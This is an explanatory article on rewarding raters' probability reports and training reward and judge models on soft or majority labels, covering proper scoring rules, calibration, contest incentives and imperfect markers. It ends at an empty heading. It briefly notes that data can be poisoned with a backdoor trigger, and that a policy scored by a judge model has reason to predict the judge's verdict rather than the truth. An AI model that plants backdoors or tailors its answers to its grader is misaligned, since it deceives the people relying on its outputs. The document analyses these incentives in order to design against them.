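# Training models on raters' probability reports: should the reward cover the whole distribution or only the top answer?

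## The question and the vocabulary it needs

To train or evaluate models, AI developers rely heavily on raters, the people who judge which of a model's answers are good. Usually a rater just picks an answer, but in some schemes raters report how probable they think it is that each answer is right. Whoever runs such a scheme has to decide whether to reward the whole set of probabilities or only the answer the rater thinks most probable.

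### One rater, three answers

Suppose a rater reads a photo caption and then a sentence about the same scene, and has to say whether the caption implies the sentence (A), contradicts it (B) or leaves the matter open (C). The rater thinks A has a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) gave annotators a task of this kind.

These numbers are the rater's credences, the probabilities the rater actually gives to the answers. As a rough illustration, someone with a credence of 0.5 in A who cares only about average winnings would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A is right. The three numbers together are the rater's credence distribution, and A is the top answer. A report is what the rater writes down, and it may differ from the credences.

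If the form has room for only one answer, the rater writes A. The record then shows that A was the rater's top answer and, since there are three answers, implies that its credence was at least a third. It leaves out that the rater thought A as likely to be wrong as right, and B more likely than C. A rater with credences of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would have filled in the form identically, and so would one with 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, describe the request for a single label as potentially "lossy" for this reason.

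Whether the missing numbers matter depends on what the record is for. If someone only needs to choose one answer, and all mistakes are equally bad, A is the best choice in this rater's view and the missing numbers would not change that. They matter when wrongly ruling out C would be especially harmful, or when a model is supposed to learn how sure it should be.

A middle option is to record the top answer with its probability, such as "A, 50%". This keeps the doubt about A but loses how the other 50% divides between B and C. Collins and colleagues collected more than this for image labels with ten categories. Their annotators gave the most probable label and its probability, could add a second label with its probability, and ticked any labels that the image definitely did not show. An annotator who gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20% leaves 10% unassigned. In the version that uses all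 of the annotators' information, the researchers spread the remainder over the labels that the annotator had not ruled out, so even a "whole" distribution can depend partly on the designer's choices.

A platform can also record all three probabilities but pay only for whether A turned out to be right, in which case the rater gains nothing by taking care over the 0.3 and the 0.2. Formulas called scoring rules can make the payment depend on every number in the report.

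### One rater's doubt and a group's disagreement

Machine-learning researchers store judgements as labels, which they use as training targets. A hard label names one answer. If A is the first of three possible answers, its hard label is (1, 0, 0). A soft label gives each answer a probability, for instance (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

Researchers can build soft labels from people's judgements in two ways. They can ask each rater for one answer and record the share of raters who chose each answer, which is called the vote distribution. Or they can ask each rater for credences, the probabilities the rater gives to each answer, and average those. Collins and colleagues write both as an average over M raters, where each rater contributes either a 1 for the chosen answer and a 0 for the others, or their credences. If every rater is certain of their answer, the two averages are the same. Otherwise they can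 differ greatly.

Take three raters who each have credences of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. All of them vote for A. The vote distribution is (1, 0, 0), while the average of their credences is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A reader who took the vote distribution for the probability that A is right would conclude that A is certain, when none of the three was more than 60% sure. Collins and colleagues push the case to its edge: if every annotator is 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another, the vote is unanimous. (Agreement between raters can justify more confidence than any of them has alone, if they noticed different things. The bare vote gives no way of working out how much more.)

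Vote shares can also suggest doubt that no rater has. If six of ten raters are certain of A and four are certain of B, the split is 60/40 even though nobody is unsure. Averaging credences does not fully fix this, because ten raters who each have credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B produce the same average. Distinguishing a rater's own doubt from disagreement between raters requires the individual reports. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) warns that two very different sets of annotations can yield the same vote shares, and recommends keeping each annotator's record. Riedler and colleagues designed their dataset along these lines, with five annotators per item who each gave a label and a confidence score from 1 to 6. A six-point score still provides much less information than a credence distribution, since it does not show which of the other two answers the annotator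 took seriously.

What a split vote means depends on the question. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) distinguishes cases where annotators hold diverse beliefs and the goal is to capture that diversity from cases where they are divided over a single true answer. A 60/40 vote on whether a cell is cancerous is evidence about the cell, but if the question is which of two jokes is funnier, there may be nothing to know beyond the split itself.

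The word "distribution" needs a qualifier whenever it appears in a training scheme. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models to predict the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer response B to response A. This probability describes the distribution of votes in a population. An output of 0.6 can occur even if every annotator is certain, and it is a different claim from "B is 60% likely to be the better response".

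### Three places where a reward enters

The best-known use of raters' judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its responses get higher scores from the second.

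The first of these models, the policy, produces the answers, and developers train it on the reward. They train the second, a judge model, to predict or replace raters' verdicts. Judge models include the "reward models" of Lambert's pipeline, which output a score, and the "autoraters" that Li and colleagues study, which are language models that compare responses in text.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward for the results, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more common. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. It observes the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching more or less at random, and after many rounds it settles on a rule, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". That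 rule is its policy. With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the room temperature and the whole response takes the place of the switch. The reward is usually a single score for that response. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward doesn't distinguish between responses with the same score, so if the score depends only on the top answer, training puts no direct pressure on any probabilities that the policy states alongside it.

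That is one place where a reward enters, but it is the last of three.

The choice between rewarding the top answer and rewarding the whole distribution first arises in how raters are paid. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran contests on a medical annotation platform in which people looked at images of white blood cells and judged whether each showed a "blast", a cancerous cell. A third of the images already had labels, and only those counted towards the leaderboard, which decided the prizes, from $30 for first place down to $1 for eighth to twelfth. In some contests people answered yes or no, and the organisers ranked them by accuracy. In others people stated the likelihood of a blast on a slider, and the organisers ranked them by a score computed from that probability. Because there were only two possible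 answers, that one probability gives the whole distribution. The first kind of contest therefore rewarded the top answer and the second rewarded the distribution, with the same images, format and prizes.

The loss that trains the judge model comes between the rater's pay and the policy's reward. A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from its target. Training adjusts the model to make that number smaller, so a loss works like a reward with the sign reversed. The usual loss for a reward model, as Lambert explains it, takes a chosen response and a rejected one, and falls as the model scores the chosen one further above the other. The target is a hard label, so a rater who was 51% sure and one who was 99% sure supply the same training example. If the designer trains the judge model towards a soft label instead, they have to say whether the label's numbers are vote shares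 or averaged credences.

At the last stage, the reward can depend only on the policy's top answer, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Alternatively, the policy can state a probability for each answer, and the reward can depend on all of those probabilities.

Developers can choose between the whole distribution and the top answer separately at each of three places: paying raters, training a judge model and rewarding the policy. Any combination is possible. For example, they could pay raters a flat fee for single picks, turn the picks into vote shares to train the judge model, and reward the policy only for naming the answer with the most votes. In their contests with sliders, Epping and colleagues paid people for stated probabilities, averaged nine people's judgements of each image and trained an image classifier on the averages. They used the distribution at the first two places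 and had no policy to reward. Evidence about one place therefore does not settle what to do at another. A payment formula that elicits careful probabilities may be wasted if the judge model's loss uses only the raters' top picks.

### The marker and the answer key

Each of these rewards is computed by comparing the report with an answer key, the set of verdicts that decide how reports score, whether or not those verdicts are true. The marker is the person, panel or procedure that gives the verdicts.

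Sometimes the answer key can reasonably be treated as the truth. Epping and colleagues also analyse an earlier set of blood-cell images labelled by three members of a haematopathology faculty, and most people would accept a panel of specialists as judges of that question. It is harder to justify an answer key for preferences between chatbot responses. In an experiment from *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), workers who compared pairs of responses received a bonus only if they agreed with the experimenters' answers on check questions placed among the comparisons. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe expert monitoring as the natural form of quality control for this kind of work, but object that preference annotators differ from one another. If two annotators want different things from a response, one who disagrees with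 the expert is not necessarily mistaken.

This brings in the second problem. A rater whose pay depends on matching someone's verdict has a reason to predict that verdict.

Suppose the earlier rater, with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, is marked by a supervisor who everyone on the project knows leans towards B on questions like this one. The rater still thinks A is the most likely answer, but puts the chance that the supervisor will say B at 0.7. Writing B will therefore probably earn the bonus, while writing A probably won't. Asking for probabilities does not obviously help, since the rater can report 0.7 for B, which is an honest forecast of the supervisor's answer but a misleading statement about the question. If the rater knew that the supervisor was never wrong, the forecast of the supervisor's answer would match the forecast of the correct one. When the supervisor is fallible, the two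 can differ.

A policy trained against a judge model is in a similar position, with the judge model as its marker. Even the wording of a question can change what a report describes. To encourage more representative answers, Collins and colleagues asked annotators to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond. An annotator who takes that request literally reports a guess at a vote distribution, which may differ from their own credence distribution.

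### Calibration

Researchers often judge probability reports by their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a rater is calibrated, 70% of the claims they rate as 70% likely turn out right, which in practice means that those claims match the answer key.

Calibration, too, can be defined over the whole distribution or only the top answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives a strict definition that covers the whole distribution. Across all the questions on which a model reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the first answer should be right 50% of the time, the second 30% and the third 20%. The paper also gives a weaker, more practical condition, top-label calibration, which concerns only the probability of the top answer.

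The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), follows the weaker condition. The calculation sorts reports into bins by the probability of the top answer. In each bin it takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share of top answers that were right, and then it averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the formula:

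$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\right|$$

Here n is the number of reports, M is the number of bins and |B_m| is the number of reports in bin m. For each bin, acc is the share of answers that are right and conf is the average stated probability. Suppose a rater gives 100 reports, which fall into two bins. The 60 reports in the first bin average 0.9 for the top answer, and 45 of those answers (75%) are right. The 40 in the second average 0.6, and 24 (60%) are right. The gaps between conf and acc are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

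A rater can have a low ECE and still know very little. If the three answers are right equally often, a rater who always reports a third for each, and picks one at random as the top answer, is calibrated but provides no useful information. ECE also doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is split among the other answers, so swapping the 0.3 and the 0.2 in the first rater's report would not change it.

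ECE also depends on how answers are marked. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes an argument by Baan and colleagues that ECE is not well defined when annotators genuinely disagree, because no single correct label exists to measure against. The paper still uses a version of ECE in which the outcome is one label drawn at random from the annotators' distribution. Suppose raters split 60/40 in favour of A on each of 100 questions, and a model reports 60% for A each time. If the key records the majority's answer, the model's top answer is always right and its ECE is 0.4. If the key records the vote of one randomly chosen rater per question, A is right about 60 times and the ECE is close to zero.

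## What each reward makes it best to report

The rater with credences of 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.2 in C can report any three probabilities that add up to 1. The report that earns the most depends on the formula used to calculate the payment from the report and the right answer. To compare formulas, we assume that the answer key is correct and that the rater wants the highest average payment. Both assumptions can fail, since markers make mistakes and people do not always respond to payments as theory predicts. We write p for the rater's credences and q for the report, so an honest rater reports q = p.

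### Four ways to pay for the same report

The simplest reward pays 1 if the report's top answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rater expects 0.5 from any report that puts A first, so (1, 0, 0) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) have the same expected reward as the honest report. Readers can therefore rely only on the top answer in each report.

The same gap appears when organisations earn rewards for data. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that pool datasets to train a shared model. If the groups agree on the statistical model and the reward is based on the log of the probability that the model gives to a hidden test set, each group does best on average by submitting its true data. Rewarding accuracy on the hidden set may not create this incentive, because a group could tamper with its data, for instance by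 planting a backdoor trigger, and lose nothing as long as the model's most likely class stayed the same.

A linear reward makes the other numbers count by paying the probability that the report gives to the right answer. The rater then expects 0.5q(A) + 0.3q(B) + 0.2q(C), which is 0.38 for the honest report. But moving 0.1 from C to A adds 0.03, and moving 0.1 from B to A adds 0.02. These gains never shrink, so the rater should give A a probability of 1, which raises the expected reward to 0.5. The linear reward is worse than the first one for anyone who wants to know the rater's doubts, because the rater expects to earn less by reporting them honestly.

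The quadratic rule corrects the linear reward. It pays twice the probability of the right answer, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities:

$$S(q, \text{correct}) = 2q_{\text{correct}} - \sum_j q_j^2$$

The squared probabilities in the honest report add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The rater receives 0.62 if A is right, 0.22 if B is and 0.02 if C is, an average of 0.38. A rater who reports certainty in A receives 1 if A is right and −1 otherwise, an average of 0. *Scoring Rules*, an online chapter on forecasting, interprets the subtracted squares as a penalty that discourages pushing a prediction all the way to 0 or 1. The payment equals 1 minus the Brier score, so paying raters by the quadratic rule gives them the same incentive as asking them to minimise their Brier score.

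The log score is the logarithm of the probability reported for the right answer. With natural logarithms, the honest report averages about −1.03. Reporting certainty in A has an expected score of minus infinity, because the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that A is wrong, in which case the score is the logarithm of zero. Even (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) averages about −2.31.

This table gives the rater's expected payment for four reports.

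| Report | Top answer only | Linear | Quadratic | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), honest | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.03 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.36 | −1.08 |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.34 | −1.09 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −∞ |

### Why the quadratic rule favours honesty

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. A rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The reward for the top answer is proper but not strictly proper, and the linear reward is not proper.

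To show that the quadratic rule is strictly proper, take the expected payment and complete the square:

$$2\sum_i p_i q_i - \sum_i q_i^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 - \sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the credences, so the rater's report cannot change it. The second sum is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. The rater's true credences are therefore the only best report, whatever they are and however many answers there are.

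By the same equation, a misreport lowers the rater's expected reward by the squared distance between the report and the credences. Reporting certainty in A lowers it by 0.38, but small departures lower it very little. If the payments are in dollars, reporting (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) costs half a cent on average. The rule makes honesty optimal but gives the rater little reason to think hard about whether C deserves 0.2 or 0.25. For the log score, the expected loss is the sum of p log(p/q) over the answers, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also zero only when q = p.

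There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and Gneiting and Raftery prove a theorem that describes them. With two answers, one can draw a rule as a graph of an honest rater's expected reward against their credence in the first answer. The quadratic rule gives a smooth U-shaped curve, with a height of 1 at either end and 0.5 in the middle. Each report corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve at one point, and a rater who misreports their credence gets the expected reward on a line that is below the curve at their true credence. Any strictly convex curve, meaning one that bends upwards everywhere, produces a strictly proper rule in this way. The reward for the top answer produces a V. All the reports on one side of the V share a line, so they have the same expected reward.

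The choice between proper rules still matters when reports are imperfect, because the rules can rank those reports differently. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasters who report 0.9 and 0.51. The quadratic rule gives the second forecaster the higher expected score, while the spherical rule, which is also strictly proper, favours the first. The rules also differ in whether raters can end up owing money. The quadratic rule never pays less than −1, so a designer can prevent this by adding a fixed fee, but no fixed fee is large enough to prevent it under the log score.

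### When the top answer is enough

A designer who could elicit the whole distribution may not need it. If someone has to act on one answer and all mistakes are equally bad, the top answer is enough, because the chance of a mistake is 1 minus the credence in the chosen answer.

This changes when some mistakes are worse than others. Let the three answers be verdicts on a chatbot's reply: A means that it is harmless, B that it is off-topic and C that it is dangerous. Treating a dangerous reply as anything else costs 10, and every other mistake costs 1. The expected costs for the same rater are then:

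- acting on A: 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.3
- acting on B: 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5
- acting on C: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8

It is best to treat the reply as dangerous, although the rater thinks that verdict is the least likely. For a second rater with credences of 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02, the expected losses are 0.68, 0.70 and 0.98, so acting on A is best. Both raters have the same top answer, so a record of top answers would not show which reply needs blocking.

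If the designer knows these costs beforehand, they can ask raters which action to take and subtract the cost of any mistake from their pay, which is cheaper than collecting distributions. The first rater would then recommend C without stating any probabilities. The whole distribution becomes useful when the costs are unknown or likely to change, or when people with different costs will use the same record, as with a public dataset.

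### Letting raters name every plausible answer

A form can also ask for more than one answer without asking for probabilities. Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, let workers tick every option they think could be right. In their example, one worker is sure that the animal in a photo is either a cheetah or a leopard, and another is sure that it is either a cheetah or a jaguar. If each could name only one animal, they might write "leopard" and "jaguar", and the two answers would not identify the animal. If each ticks both animals they consider possible, "cheetah" is the only one they both tick.

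Without the right payment, a worker could tick every option. Shah and colleagues mix in check questions with known answers and base a bonus on the worker's responses to them. A worker who ticks only the right answer to every check question gets the full bonus. Each extra tick on a check question reduces the bonus by a fixed share, ρ, and a worker who fails to tick the right answer on even one check question gets no bonus.

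With one check question and a bonus of 1, the rater with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in A, B and C expects to earn 0.5 from ticking A alone, 0.8(1 − ρ) from ticking A and B, and (1 − ρ)² from ticking all three. If ρ is 0.1, these amounts are 0.5, 0.72 and 0.81, so ticking everything is best. If ρ is 0.25, they are 0.5, 0.6 and about 0.56, so the rater should tick only A and B. In general, the rater should start with the most probable answer and keep going down the list as long as the next answer's credence is more than ρ times the combined credence of all the ticked answers, including that one. This rater should therefore leave out C once ρ passes 0.2, and B as well once it passes 0.375.

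With ρ at 0.25, the ticks show that the rater thinks B is more likely than C, which a single pick would have hidden, but they no longer show that the rater thinks A is more likely than B.

Shah and colleagues wanted workers to tick exactly those answers to which they give any probability at all, and proved that no payment can guarantee this. Roughly, if an extra tick lowers the payment, a worker with a small enough credence in an answer will leave it out. If it doesn't, workers gain nothing by leaving out answers they have ruled out. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that beliefs are coarse, with every credence either zero or larger than ρ, and cite psychological evidence that people distinguish only about seven levels of most things. Given this assumption, their payment works, and no other payment that works gives less to someone who ticks every box. With three answers, five check questions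 and a ρ of 0.25, that person would get under 6% of the bonus. But the assumption is strong. The rater in the example violates it when ρ is 0.25, because their credence of 0.2 in C is neither zero nor above 0.25, and so they leave C out.

### What a model learns from votes

The same mathematics applies to training a judge model. The model's output replaces the rater's report, the label replaces the right answer, and the loss is the negative of the score.

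If many items look alike to the model and raters' votes on each split 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C, the developer could give every item the soft label (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). They could instead ask one randomly chosen rater per item and use that rater's pick as a hard label. Or they could collect many votes per item and keep only the most popular answer, the majority label, which is always A.

With the log score as the loss, the soft label gives each item a loss of

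$$-(0.5\log q_A + 0.3\log q_B + 0.2\log q_C)$$

With single votes, half the items have a loss of −log q(A), 30% have −log q(B) and 20% have −log q(C). The average over all the items is exactly the same expression. Since the log score is strictly proper, both kinds of label lead to the same best output, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With majority labels, the loss is −log q(A) on every item, and the best output is complete certainty in A. (If the loss is the Brier score, the soft-label and single-vote losses differ by a constant 0.62, which no output can change, so their best outputs are again the same.)

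The same holds when items differ. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews a theorem about predicting outcomes from the features of each case. A rule is strictly proper exactly when only the true distribution of outcomes, given the features, minimises the expected loss on single observed outcomes. A developer can therefore reward a model for the whole distribution without collecting one from any rater. In principle, one pick per item is enough if there is plenty of data, the developer chooses raters at random and the model is flexible enough to represent the true distribution.

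Trained this way, the model learns the distribution of raters' votes, which leaves out each rater's own doubt. To teach the model that doubt, the developer has to ask raters for their credences. The developer could then train on the reported numbers directly, or on one label drawn from each report according to its probabilities. In the limit, the model would learn the average of the reported credences either way.

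The choice of labels matters more when data is limited, because sampled labels are noisy. If 100 items each have a 50% chance of being labeled A, the number of As will typically differ from 50 by about five. Soft labels don't have this error. Carpenter (2023), in *Training a classifier with a probabilistic data set*, compared labeling methods in a simulation with logistic regression, a simple model that predicts the probability of a yes. Each of 32 runs had 1,024 training items with known probabilities. Drawing a label at random from those probabilities gave better estimates than assigning the more probable label, and weighting both labels by their probabilities was better still. Fitting a linear regression to the log odds (the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by that of no) worked best. Because every method used the same number of items, the simulation doesn't show whether a developer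 with a fixed budget should buy five votes on each item or one vote on five times as many items.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes mathematically how training on majority labels affects a model. In the basic setting, m raters independently label each item with one of two answers. All raters follow the same logistic model, so they agree more often on easy items than on hard ones. A model trained on all the individual labels recovers the true probabilities. Training on majority labels inflates the model's weights by a factor that grows like the square root of m, which makes its probabilities too extreme. This happens because a majority is more reliable than a single rater. If each rater picks the better answer with probability 0.6, the majority of nine raters picks it with probability 0.73, and the majority of 25 with probability 0.85. The model learns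 to predict the majority, so collecting more votes per item makes it more overconfident about what a single rater would say.

Majority labels also slow learning about which answer is better, even though that is all they record. With m labels per item, the variance of the estimated boundary between the two answers falls like 1/m when all the labels are used, but only like 1/√m with majority labels. A majority label is informative mainly on items where the vote could have gone either way, and the share of such items shrinks as m grows.

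Cheng and colleagues also find that majority labels can have an advantage when the raters follow different models or the assumed model is wrong. In those cases, extra raters per item may stop improving the classification boundary learned from all the labels. With majority labels, the boundary improves more slowly but keeps improving, although the probabilities remain too extreme. A developer who only needs the top answer and distrusts the assumed model therefore has some reason to prefer majority labels. In the researchers' own tests, however, on two real datasets and a partly synthetic one, training on majority labels gave worse calibration and more classification errors.

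### Why prizes for the best scorers undo a proper rule

All the results about honest reports depend on raters wanting a high score. Many schemes, including the blood-cell contests of Epping and colleagues, pay only the top scorers, so contestants want to beat each other. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about outscoring a rival. Such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe, so people whose private credences are well calibrated can look overconfident.

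Witkowski and colleagues give an example with one event, one prize and two forecasters, who believe the event's probability is 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has a probability of 0.8. If the organisers had paid her a quadratic score between 0 and 1 instead, the same exaggeration would have lowered her expected payment by 0.0225. The example assumes that she can guess her rival's report, but contestants do try to. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games told the platform Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' submissions as well as the games. He then searched for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

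*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar et al., 2024) shows that honest reporting does not always give a forecaster the best chance of winning, even over many questions. In its counterexample, one forecaster knows the probability of each event, while her rivals know nothing and report 0.5 every time. Suppose that each event has a 90% chance of going the way she expects. If she honestly reports 0.9, she beats her rivals only if more than 70% of the events go her way. If she reports 0.7, she needs only more than 60%. Reporting 0.7 lowers her expected score but makes her more likely to stay ahead. A forecaster who is behind has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate and hope for a lucky streak.

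This incentive is tiny. With 32 events, she would lose about one contest in 1,200 by being honest and fewer than one in 100,000 by hedging. But a contest that rewards only the winner doesn't reward her for accuracy, so nothing offsets even this small gain. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they might win and is sufficiently unsure of the other's report. These conditions are harder to meet in a long contest between people of unequal skill, because the gap between their scores grows.

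Other adjustments that look harmless can also make a proper score improper. Weather forecasters often use skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper. According to Witkowski and colleagues, dividing each contestant's score by the total of everyone's scores also makes it improper, because the total differs between outcomes, which biases reports towards the less likely outcome.

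Subtracting the average score of the other contestants doesn't change which report is best for a contestant, because her own report has no effect on that average. Kilgour and Gerchak proposed payments of this kind in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). Witkowski and colleagues use the idea to award a single prize by lottery. With n contestants, each starts with a 1/n chance of winning, and the organisers adjust it by 1/n times the difference between that contestant's score and the others' average. The forecaster with a credence of 0.8 then has about a 50.5% chance if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 0.95, so honesty is best again. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest without some randomness can make honesty strictly best for every possible credence.

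However, the prize often goes to someone other than the best forecaster, whose chance of winning can never exceed 2/n. For contests with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Contestants still do best by reporting honestly if they also regard the events as independent, and the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

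## When the score depends on a marker's verdict and not on the truth

The results so far assume that the answer key is correct. When the key may be wrong, a strictly proper rule makes it best to report one's probability for whatever event decides the score. If the score depends on whether the marker says A, the best report is one's probability that the marker will say A.

### The best report is a forecast of the verdict

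To find that probability, the rater takes each possible truth in turn, multiplies their credence in it by the chance that the marker would then say A, and adds up the results:

$$P(\text{marker says A}) = \sum_t p_t \, P(\text{marker says A} \mid t \text{ is right})$$

Here t runs over the possible right answers, and p with the subscript t is the rater's credence in t.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The rater thinks A is 70% likely to be right, and knows from experience that the marker says A 80% of the time when A is right and 10% of the time when B is right. The chance that the marker says A is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.59 earns 0.516 on average, while reporting the honest 0.7 earns 0.492. If the payments are in dollars, the rater loses about 2.4 cents per question by reporting honestly.

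The formula also covers the supervisor from the first section who leans towards B. Suppose that supervisor says B with probability 0.6 when A is right, 0.9 when B is right and 0.65 when C is right. A rater with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in A, B and C then puts the chance of a B verdict at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.7.

If the reward covers only the top answer, the rater with a credence of 0.7 in A still names A, because the chance of an A verdict is 0.59, which is more than half. A rater with a credence of 0.55 does better by naming B, despite believing that A is more likely, because the chance of an A verdict is then 0.485.

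| Credence in A | Best report for A under a proper rule | Honest top answer | Best top answer to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.765 | A | A |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | A | A |
| 0.55 | 0.485 | A | B |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | B | B |

With this marker, the best probability report is 0.1 plus 0.7 times the rater's credence in A. It differs from the credence everywhere except at one third, but it rises steadily as the credence rises. The best top answer is honest except when the credence is between 0.5 and about 0.57, where the rater does better to answer B despite thinking A more likely. A designer who wants only top answers may therefore find a fairly reliable marker good enough, despite some wrong labels on the closest questions. Those labels are hard to correct because a reversed B looks the same as an honest one. Probability reports preserve the order of the raters' credences, so someone who knows the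 marker's error rates can recover the credences from the reports.

The effect of a marker's errors depends on whether they favour one answer. If the marker is wrong 20% of the time whichever answer is right, a rater with a credence of 0.7 should report 0.62. Reports move towards one half but never cross it, so the top answer stays the same. But suppose a reviewer flags 45% of dangerous chatbot replies and 2% of harmless ones. Then even a rater who is certain that a reply is dangerous should name "harmless", and so should everyone else, so the top answers carry no information. Probability reports would still range from 0.02 to 0.45 and show which replies worried the raters.

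### Correcting the score for known error rates

If the designer knows the marker's error rates, they can easily recover the rater's belief in the example: (0.59 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.7. But this correction assumes that the rater adjusted the report to suit the marker. If the rater ignored the marker and honestly reported 0.7, the correction gives 0.86.

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, correct the payment instead. Let S(q, A) be the proper score that report q would earn if A were right, and S(q, B) the score if B were right. Write a for the chance that the marker misses A when A is right (0.2 in the example) and b for the chance that the marker says A when B is right (0.1). The rater then receives one of two payments, depending on the verdict:

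$$R(q, \text{A}) = \frac{(1-b)\,S(q,\text{A}) - a\,S(q,\text{B})}{1-a-b}$$

$$R(q, \text{B}) = \frac{(1-a)\,S(q,\text{B}) - b\,S(q,\text{A})}{1-a-b}$$

When A is right, the rater gets the payment for an A verdict 80% of the time and the payment for a B verdict 20% of the time. The S(q, B) terms cancel in the average, leaving S(q, A). When B is right, the S(q, A) terms cancel in the same way, leaving S(q, B). On average the rater earns what they would earn with a perfect marker, so honest reporting is again the best strategy, and a rater who trusts the designer's figures can ignore the marker.

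The drawback of the surrogate rule is that its rewards are more spread out. Under the quadratic rule with a perfect key, a report of 0.7 for A gets 0.82 if A is right and 0.02 if it isn't. The surrogate rule gives 1.05 after an A verdict and −0.09 after a B verdict. The average is 0.58 either way, but the gap between the two rewards is 1/0.7 times as wide. With a marker who is right only 60% of the time on both kinds of question, the gap is five times as wide as with a perfect key. If the two error rates add up to 1, the verdict is unrelated to the truth and the formula divides by zero.

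The correction also depends on the rates being right for each question. Under the payments in the example, a rater who puts the chance of an A verdict at r should report (r − 0.1)/0.7, whatever the marker's actual rates on that question. Suppose that 0.8 and 0.1 are averages over easy and hard questions. On an easy question, where the marker never errs, r equals the rater's credence of 0.7 and the best report is 0.86. On a hard one, the marker might say A 60% of the time when A is right and 30% when it is wrong. Then r is 0.51 and the best report is about 0.59. So correcting with average rates makes the report too high on the easy question and too low on the hard one. Liu, Wang and Chen avoid this by assuming that the rates are the same for every task. A designer who doesn't know the rates has to test the marker on questions that have established answers and resemble the rest.

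The proof also assumes that the rater's evidence helps predict the marker's verdict only by helping predict the truth. This assumption fails whenever the same thing misleads both the rater and the marker. If a rater is tempted to accept a fluent but wrong answer, the marker will probably be tempted too, so a rater who notices the temptation should consider a marking error more likely than the average error rate implies.

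It fails completely if raters know the marker's view of a particular item. For a rater who is sure that the marker will say A, r is 1 and (r − 0.1)/0.7 is about 1.29. Reports cannot exceed 1, so the rater does best to report certainty in A, whatever they believe the true answer is. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, makes the general point that repeating a known reference answer always scores higher than reporting one's own information. The later version excludes such "side information" by assumption, and states that no mechanism without access to the truth can elicit honest predictions from people who have side information.

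### Experts who want to look well informed

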